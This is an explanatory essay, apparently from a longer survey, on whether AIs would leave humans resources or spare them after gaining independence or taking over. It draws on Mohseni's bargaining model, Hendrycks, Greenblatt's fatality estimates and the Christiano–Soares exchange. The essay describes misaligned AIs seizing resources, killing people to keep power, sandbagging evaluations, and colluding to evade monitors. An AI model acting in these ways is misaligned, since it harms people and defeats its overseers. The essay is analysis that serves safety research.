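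### Governments that no longer need their people

Smith expects governments to prevent mass starvation, because societies have seldom allowed a few people to own everything while the rest die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that we can't rely on this, because governments have served their people partly out of need. They need workers to tax, officials to run public services, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. AI could take over all of these roles. A government that got its revenue from AI profits and kept order with machines would lose little by ignoring its citizens.

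Humans could be outbid without any AI planning it. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one institution to fix problems in another can make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the government gains power over them that it didn't have when it depended on their taxes.

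They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay as rich as they are now or become richer, while AI comes to control nearly everything else. In "absolute disempowerment", AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them struggling to meet their basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Of the four outcomes set out earlier, relative disempowerment is at least as good as the one where people keep what they had before AI, and absolute disempowerment is the one where they survive on what remains, if they can.

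Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such states tend to answer less to their citizens. But several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits, and Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The evidence therefore more strongly supports the prediction that people would lose influence than the prediction that they would lose their livelihoods. It is still limited evidence about AI, because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers.

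*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That may not happen, because chip factories and power grids need stable societies, and people who were being priced out of food would have strong reason to disrupt them while they still could. A sufficiently automated police force might prevent such disruption, so people have the best chance of securing land or an income by law while the government still needs them.

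## What humans can hold once AI no longer needs them

An AI that needs people's work has a reason to treat them well, even if it doesn't care about them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni examines how much that reason protects people. "Mutualism" is biologists' term for a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be alone. Fearon's and Goldstein's models compare peace with war, but Mohseni compares a peaceful deal with life before AI, because a deal can be better than war for both sides and still leave one of them much poorer than before.

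### Dividing one unit

In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. Human welfare is

u = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s. If it makes resources five times as productive, people get back to 0.632 once sx = 1, so a share of 0.2 is enough.

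The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves of its own goal with one unit of resources. With full human cooperation, its output is κ(1 − x). People cooperate only if they get some minimum share, enough to keep workers fed and institutions running. If they get less, output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. This fraction is the AI's *independence*. At θ = 0 the AI can make nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it makes just as much without them. The AI's payoff is

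(1 − α) × output + α × u

where α is its *care*, the weight it gives to human welfare for its own sake.

If the two sides fail to agree, humans lose a fraction δ of their old welfare. The AI gets what it could make alone with all the resources, minus any damage people can do, which is a fraction γ of its full output. These are the disagreement points. Mohseni assumes that the sides settle on the split that maximises

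(humans' gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

where each gain is the improvement on that side's disagreement point, and p is the AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1.

This kind of bargain guarantees people their disagreement point, the welfare they would have if bargaining broke down, but not the 0.632 they had before AI. Suppose a breakdown would halve their old welfare, either through fighting or because the AI would outbid them for land. Their disagreement point is then 0.316, which with s = 5 takes a share of 7.6 percent. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer barely more than that. People will accept because refusing would be worse, and they will end up about half as well off as they were before AI. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely, as long as a 7.6 percent share is enough for them to keep working.

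### What an AI without care would pay

An AI that doesn't care about people (α = 0) gives them resources only to maintain its own output. It produces κ(1 − x) if it gives them x and θκ if it works alone, so it never gives them more than 1 − θ. The table shows what this means for people when s = 5.

| AI's independence | Most it would give humans | Human welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
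|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 145% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 123% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 62% |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |

So exchange can keep people above their old welfare only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. Capability doesn't affect the comparison, because κ multiplies the AI's output both with and without people. An AI a thousand times as capable would give people the same share if it needed them just as much. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need people less, but the model doesn't prove it.

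Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ. Moving to a rival AI, one of the protections in Thompson's model, therefore stops helping people once no AI needs them.

Once the AI no longer needs people at all, their only leverage is threats. An AI that doesn't care about them will let them keep a share of 0.2 only if they could destroy more than 0.2 of what it could make. That gets harder as the AI improves. If people can destroy 3 units of output, they can threaten 30 percent of what an AI with κ = 10 would make, but only 0.3 percent at κ = 1,000. While the AI still needs people a little, the leverage from their help adds to the leverage from their threats. With θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.15, for example, the AI might give them a share of up to 0.25. But it would then be giving people more than their help was worth, and it would do better in a world without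 them.

### How much care it would take

Once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, only care can keep them above their old welfare. Leaving people 0.2 costs the AI 0.2κ of its own goal and produces human welfare of 0.632. For this to be worthwhile, α × 0.632 must be greater than (1 − α) × 0.2κ, which means

α > 0.2κ / (0.2κ + 0.632)

α has to be at least 0.76 at κ = 10 and at least 0.997 at κ = 1,000. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, α would have to be slightly higher, 0.84 and 0.998, because the AI stops giving resources away once the next small amount is worth more to it than the welfare that amount would add.

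How close to perfect the AI's care for people must be in these numbers depends on the units. If we count the AI's paperclips in boxes of a hundred, a κ of 1,000 becomes 10 and the required care drops from 0.997 to 0.76, although nothing about the AI has changed. Mohseni acknowledges this and relies only on the trend. Stated in a way that doesn't depend on units, the condition is that the AI must care more about keeping people at their old standard of living than about a fifth of everything it could make.

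Whether an AI must care more about humans as it becomes more capable depends on its goal. If every paperclip is worth as much to it as the last, then when its output rises a hundredfold, it must value human welfare a hundred times as much. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals, but it is a stronger assumption than that the AI always wants a little more. The care required of Cohen's camera-guarding agent would stay bounded because its reward has a ceiling. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42 percent of them required care of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did when it stayed independent of capability.

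The minimum care also stays bounded if people's own productivity keeps up. Suppose κ rises from 10 to 1,000 while s rises from 5 to 500. People then need a share of only 0.002, and the minimum care stays at 0.76. Enlarging the total wouldn't raise the minimum either. If people need 100 units of energy to live as they did before, the AI gives up whatever it could make with those 100 units, whether it has a thousand others or a billion. The minimum rises when the AI finds better uses for each unit faster than people do.

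Mohseni expects the required care to keep rising because technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point. But Landauer's principle also limits how much computing an AI can get out of a joule, so the required care would eventually stop rising, though perhaps at a level that is very hard to reach.

Training might also produce an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as smiles on a camera, instead of welfare itself. If real welfare has a weight of one half in the stand-in and the rest of the stand-in is fixed, an AI whose care for the stand-in is 0.9 bargains like one whose care for real welfare is 0.82.

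People might want the power to correct the AI as well as resources. Suppose they put a quarter of their total weight on control, and no amount of wealth would make up for losing all control. Suppose also that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and expects to achieve its goal fully. If full control gave people a 10 percent chance of changing the AI's goal, the AI would accept full control only if its care were at least 0.29. If the chance were 50 percent, its care would have to be at least 0.67. So an AI must care more to accept more effective oversight. This requirement does not grow with capability, and it applies even to an AI with a satiable goal.

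### When there are many AIs

An AI that cares enough about people could still be outgrown by one that cares less. In another part of the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share of 0.2, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, so its expected penalty is σq. If this penalty is less than 0.2, the misaligned variants spread.

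Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 percent of what each of those has. The expected penalty is 0.15, so a misaligned variant keeps 0.85 of each unit on average, while an aligned one keeps 0.80. Starting from 1 percent of the population, misaligned variants would make up half of it after about 92 periods and 99 percent after 184. If the monitors took 60 percent, the expected penalty would be 0.30, so misaligned variants would keep only 0.70 and would die out.

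The monitors may also be AIs, and if misaligned AIs never report one another, detection becomes less likely as they spread. In the version with the 60 percent penalty, misaligned AIs would have to start as more than a third of the population to take over, and below that they would die out. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The penalty has to exceed what the aligned variants give up, so generosity is easier to protect when they give up less. If people needed only 0.002, a penalty just above 0.002 would suffice. Without penalties, a few caring AIs would not be enough, because each would rather the others gave up resources, and those that did would grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to 0.2 or below.

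Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a broader argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants multiply faster. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will therefore favour AIs that deceive, gain power and pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

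Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the ones that bite or not letting them breed. They argue that the result of selection depends on who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AIs to copy and which to retire, so on this view AI is closer to a domestic animal than to a wild one. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision, could be a grave danger. They also warn that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AIs.

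*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that we have no reason to fear that AI will want to enslave or exterminate us, because developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive. But an AI that is submissive to its own user can still take resources from everyone else, like the selfish agents that spread in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

In Mohseni's terms, breeders impose penalties, and domestication works as long as those penalties are large enough. Breeders can see when an animal bites, but developers might not see that an AI is misaligned if it behaves well whenever they are watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the idea that natural selection builds up selfishness from nothing, but it doesn't answer Mohseni's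 result, which needs only one misaligned variant to appear for any reason, including a careless training run.

### Who has the leverage

An AI may depend heavily on human work without any particular human gaining from it. Suppose the AI is half independent, so human help is worth up to half of all resources to it. Suppose also that two identical groups could each provide all the help it needs. If one group asks for 40 percent of resources, the other can offer to do the work for 30. With the earlier numbers, the groups will undercut each other until the winner gets 7.6 percent, which is no better than having no deal. A single group that controlled all the help could hold out for far more. Leverage therefore depends on controlling something the AI can't get elsewhere, and whoever controls it might be a company, a government or a very well organised union.

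Mohseni gives an example in which an elite of 5 percent of people control what the AI depends on, such as its chips. The elite stay above their old welfare until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI has no care for them. The other 95 percent need the AI's care to be at least 0.81 when it is only half independent. Most of that gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining power and losses as the elite, the majority would need no care when the AI is half independent. But people whom an employer can easily replace usually have less bargaining power, so the assumption is reasonable.

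### How much AI needs people in late 2026

An AI running in a data centre can operate without people for a few minutes. Over weeks it needs them to run power stations, repair cooling systems and replace failed parts, and over years it needs them to make new chips. If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most electricity grids would probably fail within days. So AI still has almost no long-run independence from people, however much software it writes.

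Chips are probably the hardest part of this chain to automate. A modern chip factory relies on very pure chemicals, spare parts and specialised machines from many countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and people build, install and service them. To replace its own hardware without human help, an AI would have to automate ASML's suppliers as well as ASML.

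AI would need robots for most of this work. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models practised each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid and then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing tunes on a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

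Robots are doing useful but narrow work in factories. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them for the production line, with a 96 percent success rate. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), this was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved. That rate is good for sorting brackets, but a robot that gets each step of a 20-step repair right 96 percent of the time would finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time.

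AI is quickly getting better at controlling robots. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent of trials on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had done in 143 earlier attempts on that test. Across the five robot benchmarks tracked in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

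These gains may at first do little to make AI independent of people. If keeping the computers running takes a hundred kinds of work and machines can do 99 of them, the computers still stop without the people who do the last one. Independence could stay near zero for years and then rise steeply as machines take over the last few jobs, though stockpiles of spare parts would make the change a little more gradual. In Mohseni's main illustration, it rises steadily instead. A late, steep rise would keep people's leverage high for longer but give them less warning before they lost it.

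### Stopping in time

People could halt AI development before they lose their leverage, if they knew when to do it. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of what AI needs, such as labour, chips and power, still requires people, because tests of capability may mislead. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI benefits from looking less capable. If being allowed to continue is worth 10 to it and evaluators detect the pretence 60 percent of the time, it will hide its ability when the loss from hiding is less than 4. In the model, both aligned and misaligned AIs do this, so finding that an AI has hidden its ability doesn't show that its goals are bad.

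A little care can make a needless halt more likely. In one example, Mohseni counted the cases across a grid of possible futures where people halt even though both they and the AI would have preferred some later deal that the AI can't credibly promise.

| AI's care | Futures with a needless halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

An AI with moderate care for people treats them well while it still needs them, so they have more to lose by letting it become independent. A care level of 0.8 makes people much better off while the AI needs them, but is too weak to protect them once it doesn't. These numbers come from one set of parameters, but the reasoning is plausible.

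### Kindness without justice

In 1751, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us regret mistreating them. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" but would not be under any "restraint of justice". They would own things only as long as we allowed it. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, takes the passage to mean that justice requires roughly equal power. The philosopher Annette Baier adds in *Hume on Resentment* that real society, for Hume, includes only those whose interests help to shape its rules.

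Justice in this sense depends on the weaker side's leverage, while gentle usage depends on the stronger side's care. Mohseni's result is close to Hume's, but adds a condition for when justice gives way to gentle usage. Hume, however, was writing as one of the strong and could assume that they had some sympathy for the weak, while an AI might have none. He knew that even human sympathy was unreliable, and wrote that Europeans' sense of superiority over American Indians had led them to abandon both justice and humanity.

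Hume thought that animals were in much the same position as his imaginary creatures. Yet cattle and dogs are numerous, and human cells still contain mitochondria, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria. These cases suggest that very unequal partnerships can last. Mohseni replies that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the job it needed them for. This is a good objection to the hope that people and AI will remain partners, but a weaker one to the hope that people will merely survive. Some owners keep horses just for the pleasure of riding them, and survival may take much less care than keeping people at their old standard of living.

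Another objection is that an AI which doesn't need people can simply leave them alone. Mohseni concedes that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, they lose none of their old welfare when talks fail (δ = 0). Losing leverage therefore harms people only if the AI also wants what they have, so Mohseni's conclusion relies on premises 2 and 3 just as much as Cohen's does.

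People might also rely on institutions. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the model is whoever controls it, and α is how much those people care about everyone else. This is right, but the claim that the care needed rises towards perfect is less convincing for people than for an AI that maximizes paperclips, because most people value additional resources less as they get richer. The claim could still hold for a ruler who wanted as much power as possible.

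A law that protected people after they had lost their leverage would need an enforcer. Mohseni argues that this would be either another AI, whose own care for people would then matter, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. The argument is sound, but it calls two very different tasks alignment. Training an AI never to take land from its owner might be much easier, and easier to check, than training it to value human welfare above a fifth of everything it could achieve.

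## Whether a superintelligence would leave humans a small share

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large that it would have no use for our small part. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 by comparing the Earth's sunlight to a billionaire's money. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction by leaving a gap for us. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but he is unlikely to give it to a stranger who asks, and an AI might likewise not leave us our sunlight.

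Yudkowsky grants that Arnault, with his $170 billion, might well spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to. But his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase much more than his wealth would. The comparison shows that the fact that sparing us would take few resources gives an AI no reason to do it. It doesn't rule out other reasons, and if the AI had one, how little it would take to spare us would matter a great deal.

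How much the AI would give up also depends on what it would leave for humans. If it made food from electricity at 20 percent efficiency, it could feed everyone alive with one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about a sixth of a cent.

### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Like the agent that stripped both the desert and the valley, it could burn living things for energy and collect sunlight too. Collectors surrounding the Sun would freeze the Earth even if the AI needed nothing from it. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival, and Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

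The energy in living things matters only at the start. Burning the whole biosphere would release roughly as much energy as the world would use in 35 years at today's rate, but sunlight brings that much energy to the Earth every day or two.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied under the post that Soares should put numbers on the gain. Christiano's own guess was that killing people would get the AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that would come from speed, since industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies are moving out of reach, a month's delay would lose the AI one in 60 billion of them, which is within Christiano's range. Letting people keep the Sun afterwards would mean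 giving up far less, about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight within reach.

Christiano also thinks that a powerful AI could guard against a second superintelligence using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's body. These replies are convincing if the AI already controls the planet. A weaker AI might not be able to spare the guards, and Christiano agrees that it might kill a lot of people because it couldn't otherwise be sure they weren't a threat.

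If the gain is this small, a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to protect the environment, and they would spend more than $100 a year to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they don't believe in. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, which is much lower than Soares and Yudkowsky would put it but still high.

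Soares replied that the post was only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. The two therefore agree about what such an AI would do. Their main disagreement is about how likely an AI is to be that indifferent.

### Whether slight care is easier to get than full care

Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny amount of care would be enough, but thinks it is no easier to create than a large amount. According to the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, he compared the problem to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

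The comparison is apt if care for people is complicated and developers must build it on purpose. But nobody built humans to care about whales, and many people care about them a little. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care slightly, positively or negatively, about the civilisation that created it. Today's AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people matter a great deal, and developers then train them to be helpful. That doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would care about people, but it makes confidence that it wouldn't care at all seem strange.

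Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI would have to care in the right way. An AI that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might also want to alter us before preserving us, just as a human conservationist with enough power might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature.

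People would survive in several of these futures, so the argument gives more reason to doubt that humans would live well than to doubt that they would survive. It still gives some reason to doubt survival, because an AI that likes something about humans could get more of it from a substitute, such as simulated people who constantly praise its work. The AI's care would save people alive today only if it cared about those particular people.

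### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, excluding cases where they got it through deals with people that they then largely kept. On that assumption, Greenblatt expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. These estimates treat drastically altering people without their consent as killing them, but don't treat copying a willing person's mind onto a computer that way.

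| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AIs expand their industry and make the Earth unlivable | 15% | About 15% of people, on average |
| AIs kill people to win power or keep it | 5%, if expansion has not already caused extinction | With extinction included, about 25% of people, on average |
| AIs want people dead, or want to remake them | 4% | Another 4% chance that many die |

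The largest risk of extinction comes from industry, and even slight care for people could remove most of that risk. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a little motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that this motivation would fail to protect them. That gives about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a little motivation exists and is enough. Stronger motives, or AIs with no wish to expand quickly, raise people's chances slightly, which leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large fraction of them.

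Slight care protects humans much less from the other two causes. An AI in the middle of a fight for power may gain far more than a billionth by releasing a pandemic. Failed attempts to take power could also kill many people before any AI succeeds.

Greenblatt says these are guesses, and the total is very sensitive to the 85 percent chance of slight care. One reader who accepted much of the reasoning put that chance at no more than 10 or 15 percent. This reader thought that developers who had managed to make an AI care about actual humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. Changing only that estimate, from 85 percent to 15, lowers the chance that slight care exists and is enough from about 70 percent to 12.

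Care at this level might also protect people without protecting much else. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as minds on computers might take a trillionth. Housing their bodies in a shelter would take an amount somewhere in between, so an AI that cared just enough to do that could still boil the oceans.

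### When slight care is not enough

Only a patient AI would lose little from a month's delay. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 a year would lose 0.4 percent of everything it values by waiting a month, about 250 million times the one part in 60 billion that a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes, however, that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over in the first place, as in Saklakov's model, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

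Competition can make delay risky even for a patient AI. Suppose two equally strong AIs double their resources every month, and one holds back for a month to keep the Earth livable. It then has half as much as its rival, and in a very decisive contest (r = 3 in the formula used earlier) its chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 11 percent. If both held back, neither would fall behind, but each would have to trust the other to do it. Christiano considers a war or race between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to get so far ahead that any such fight would be short.

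An AI might also care a little about humans but never act on it. A large haulage company may prefer that its lorries not run over hedgehogs, yet never get round to making a cheap route change that might save hundreds of them. Greenblatt thinks an AI could neglect people in the same way but probably wouldn't, because an AI planning the industrial use of an entire planet would be better than a haulage company at keeping track of small things.

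There are also reasons to think that a takeover would kill either very few people or everyone, and seldom a number in between. People would resist as the oceans heated up. They might stop the AI early, but if they failed, they would have given it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they collapse, and then deaths can rise suddenly. An AI that could kill half of humanity would probably soon be able to kill everyone, so it would stop at half only if it chose to.

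This reasoning is strongest while the outcome of the fight is still open. After a takeover as complete as the one Greenblatt assumes, people could do little to provoke the AI, and it might leave the survivors alone because they were harmless. The native peoples of the Americas lost most of their population after 1492, but many of these peoples survived. However, their conquerors could not have killed everyone and mostly did not want to.

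### Curiosity, aliens and simulations

An AI that felt nothing for people might still spare them for another reason, and Elon Musk suggests curiosity. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, when launching xAI, said a superintelligence trained to be as curious as possible would be safest, because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids combined. Musk still held this view in a podcast broadcast in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese summary of the podcast, Musk expects a superintelligence to treat people as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance without trying to rule them.

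But a curious AI might find humans more interesting than asteroids and still not preserve us. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that it could almost certainly turn our matter and energy into something it found more interesting. It also wouldn't need to keep all eight billion of us. People find chimpanzees interesting, but chimpanzees are endangered, partly because people clear the forests they live in.

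Distant civilisations might give an AI a reason to keep people alive. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might spare us if it thinks it could one day meet aliens or their AIs, who might reward it for this or trust it more. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending a message into space that asks its recipients to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and promises that we will do the same for theirs. The AI would also learn of the message and could take it into account when deciding how to treat us.

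Selling humans to aliens would save us only if the aliens cared about humans in particular. If they would be just as pleased with a trillion other happy creatures, the AI could sell them those instead. They might also be satisfied with a recording of humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible way for humanity to go on living after a superintelligence arrives is that the AI keeps records of the people it killed and meets aliens who want a copy, and the aliens then run digital humans for their own purposes.

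Some researchers extend the idea to civilisations that the AI could never meet. In an *acausal trade*, two parties who cannot communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. People in a branch of history where AI turned out well might, through such a trade, reward AIs in other branches for sparing their humans. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that this would motivate an AI at about 1 percent, because branches where AI turned out well may be so rare that they could offer very little.

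The AI might also wonder whether its world is real. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated their creators, and then reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in such a test. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it would lose everything by killing people, its expected loss from killing them would be 60,000 times its loss from waiting a month. But simulators could be testing for almost anything, and if a test that rewards killing people is equally likely, the two incentives cancel out. An AI that cares only about the real world also may not care what happens to it in a simulation.

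A superintelligence would give up so little by leaving humans a small share that even far-fetched reasons like these could persuade it to do so. But an AI that took them seriously would also have to weigh many other far-fetched reasons, and no one can predict what it would conclude.

### Why such a small amount of care could be enough

These claims about slight care seem to contradict Mohseni's result in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that nearly perfect care can be required. The difference may come from their standards. Mohseni asks what would leave people as well off as they were before AI, which in the main example takes a fifth of all resources. Christiano and Greenblatt ask what would keep people alive, and they compare the resources needed with everything the AI could reach in billions of galaxies. Even the whole Earth is a tiny fraction of that total, so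 people might keep their old standard of living with much less than a fifth.

Christiano and Mohseni also measure an AI's care for humans differently. Christiano measures it by the share of resources the AI would give up, and a fixed share gives humans more as the AI's total grows. Mohseni measures it by the weight the AI puts on human welfare, and a fixed weight protects people less as the AI finds better uses for each unit of resources.

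An example adapted from the sceptical reader's comment shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI counts every person it kills as a loss of 1 and every star it gets to use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people is then as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up our solar system to spare them. But it would wait only about three and a half hours to save everyone on Earth. The starlight within reach equals that of about 10²⁰ Suns, and the AI would lose more than a billion of them by waiting a month. A perfectly patient AI that was willing to give up a billionth of whatever it could reach would wait five years.

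Both of these AIs care slightly about people, but only one would accept the month's delay that Christiano thinks people need. So we would need to know both that an AI cares a little and whether its care grows with its opportunities.

### What spared humans would have

Even if an AI spared people, they would have lost control of resources. If it left the Earth as it was, they could keep as much as they had before AI, the second-best of the four outcomes. If it kept them in a shelter on a ruined planet, they would live on whatever it left them. If it stored their genes to restart humanity at a more convenient time, everyone now alive would die, which would be the worst outcome for them whether or not the AI ever restarted humanity.

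People might live well on a small share. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence with no use for people would have no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals, and that if it kept them at all, it could easily keep them well. One commenter objects that this depends on a fragile balance, since a little less care would mean extinction and a little more would mean a real share of power. But by Christiano's figures the range is wide. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources and a real share of power means at least a hundredth, people would be alive but powerless at any level of care between the two, a ten-million-fold range.

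Yudkowsky and Soares think that even this outcome is very unlikely and would be nothing to celebrate. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare it to drinking poison and being saved by a brilliant doctor but left paralysed from the neck down. Someone who mainly wants to live and wants their children to live may see a much bigger difference between that outcome and death than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The survivors would still have no way to hold the AI to an arrangement they had never negotiated. Any civilisation eventually uses up the energy within its reach, so the size of their share would also limit how long their descendants could last.
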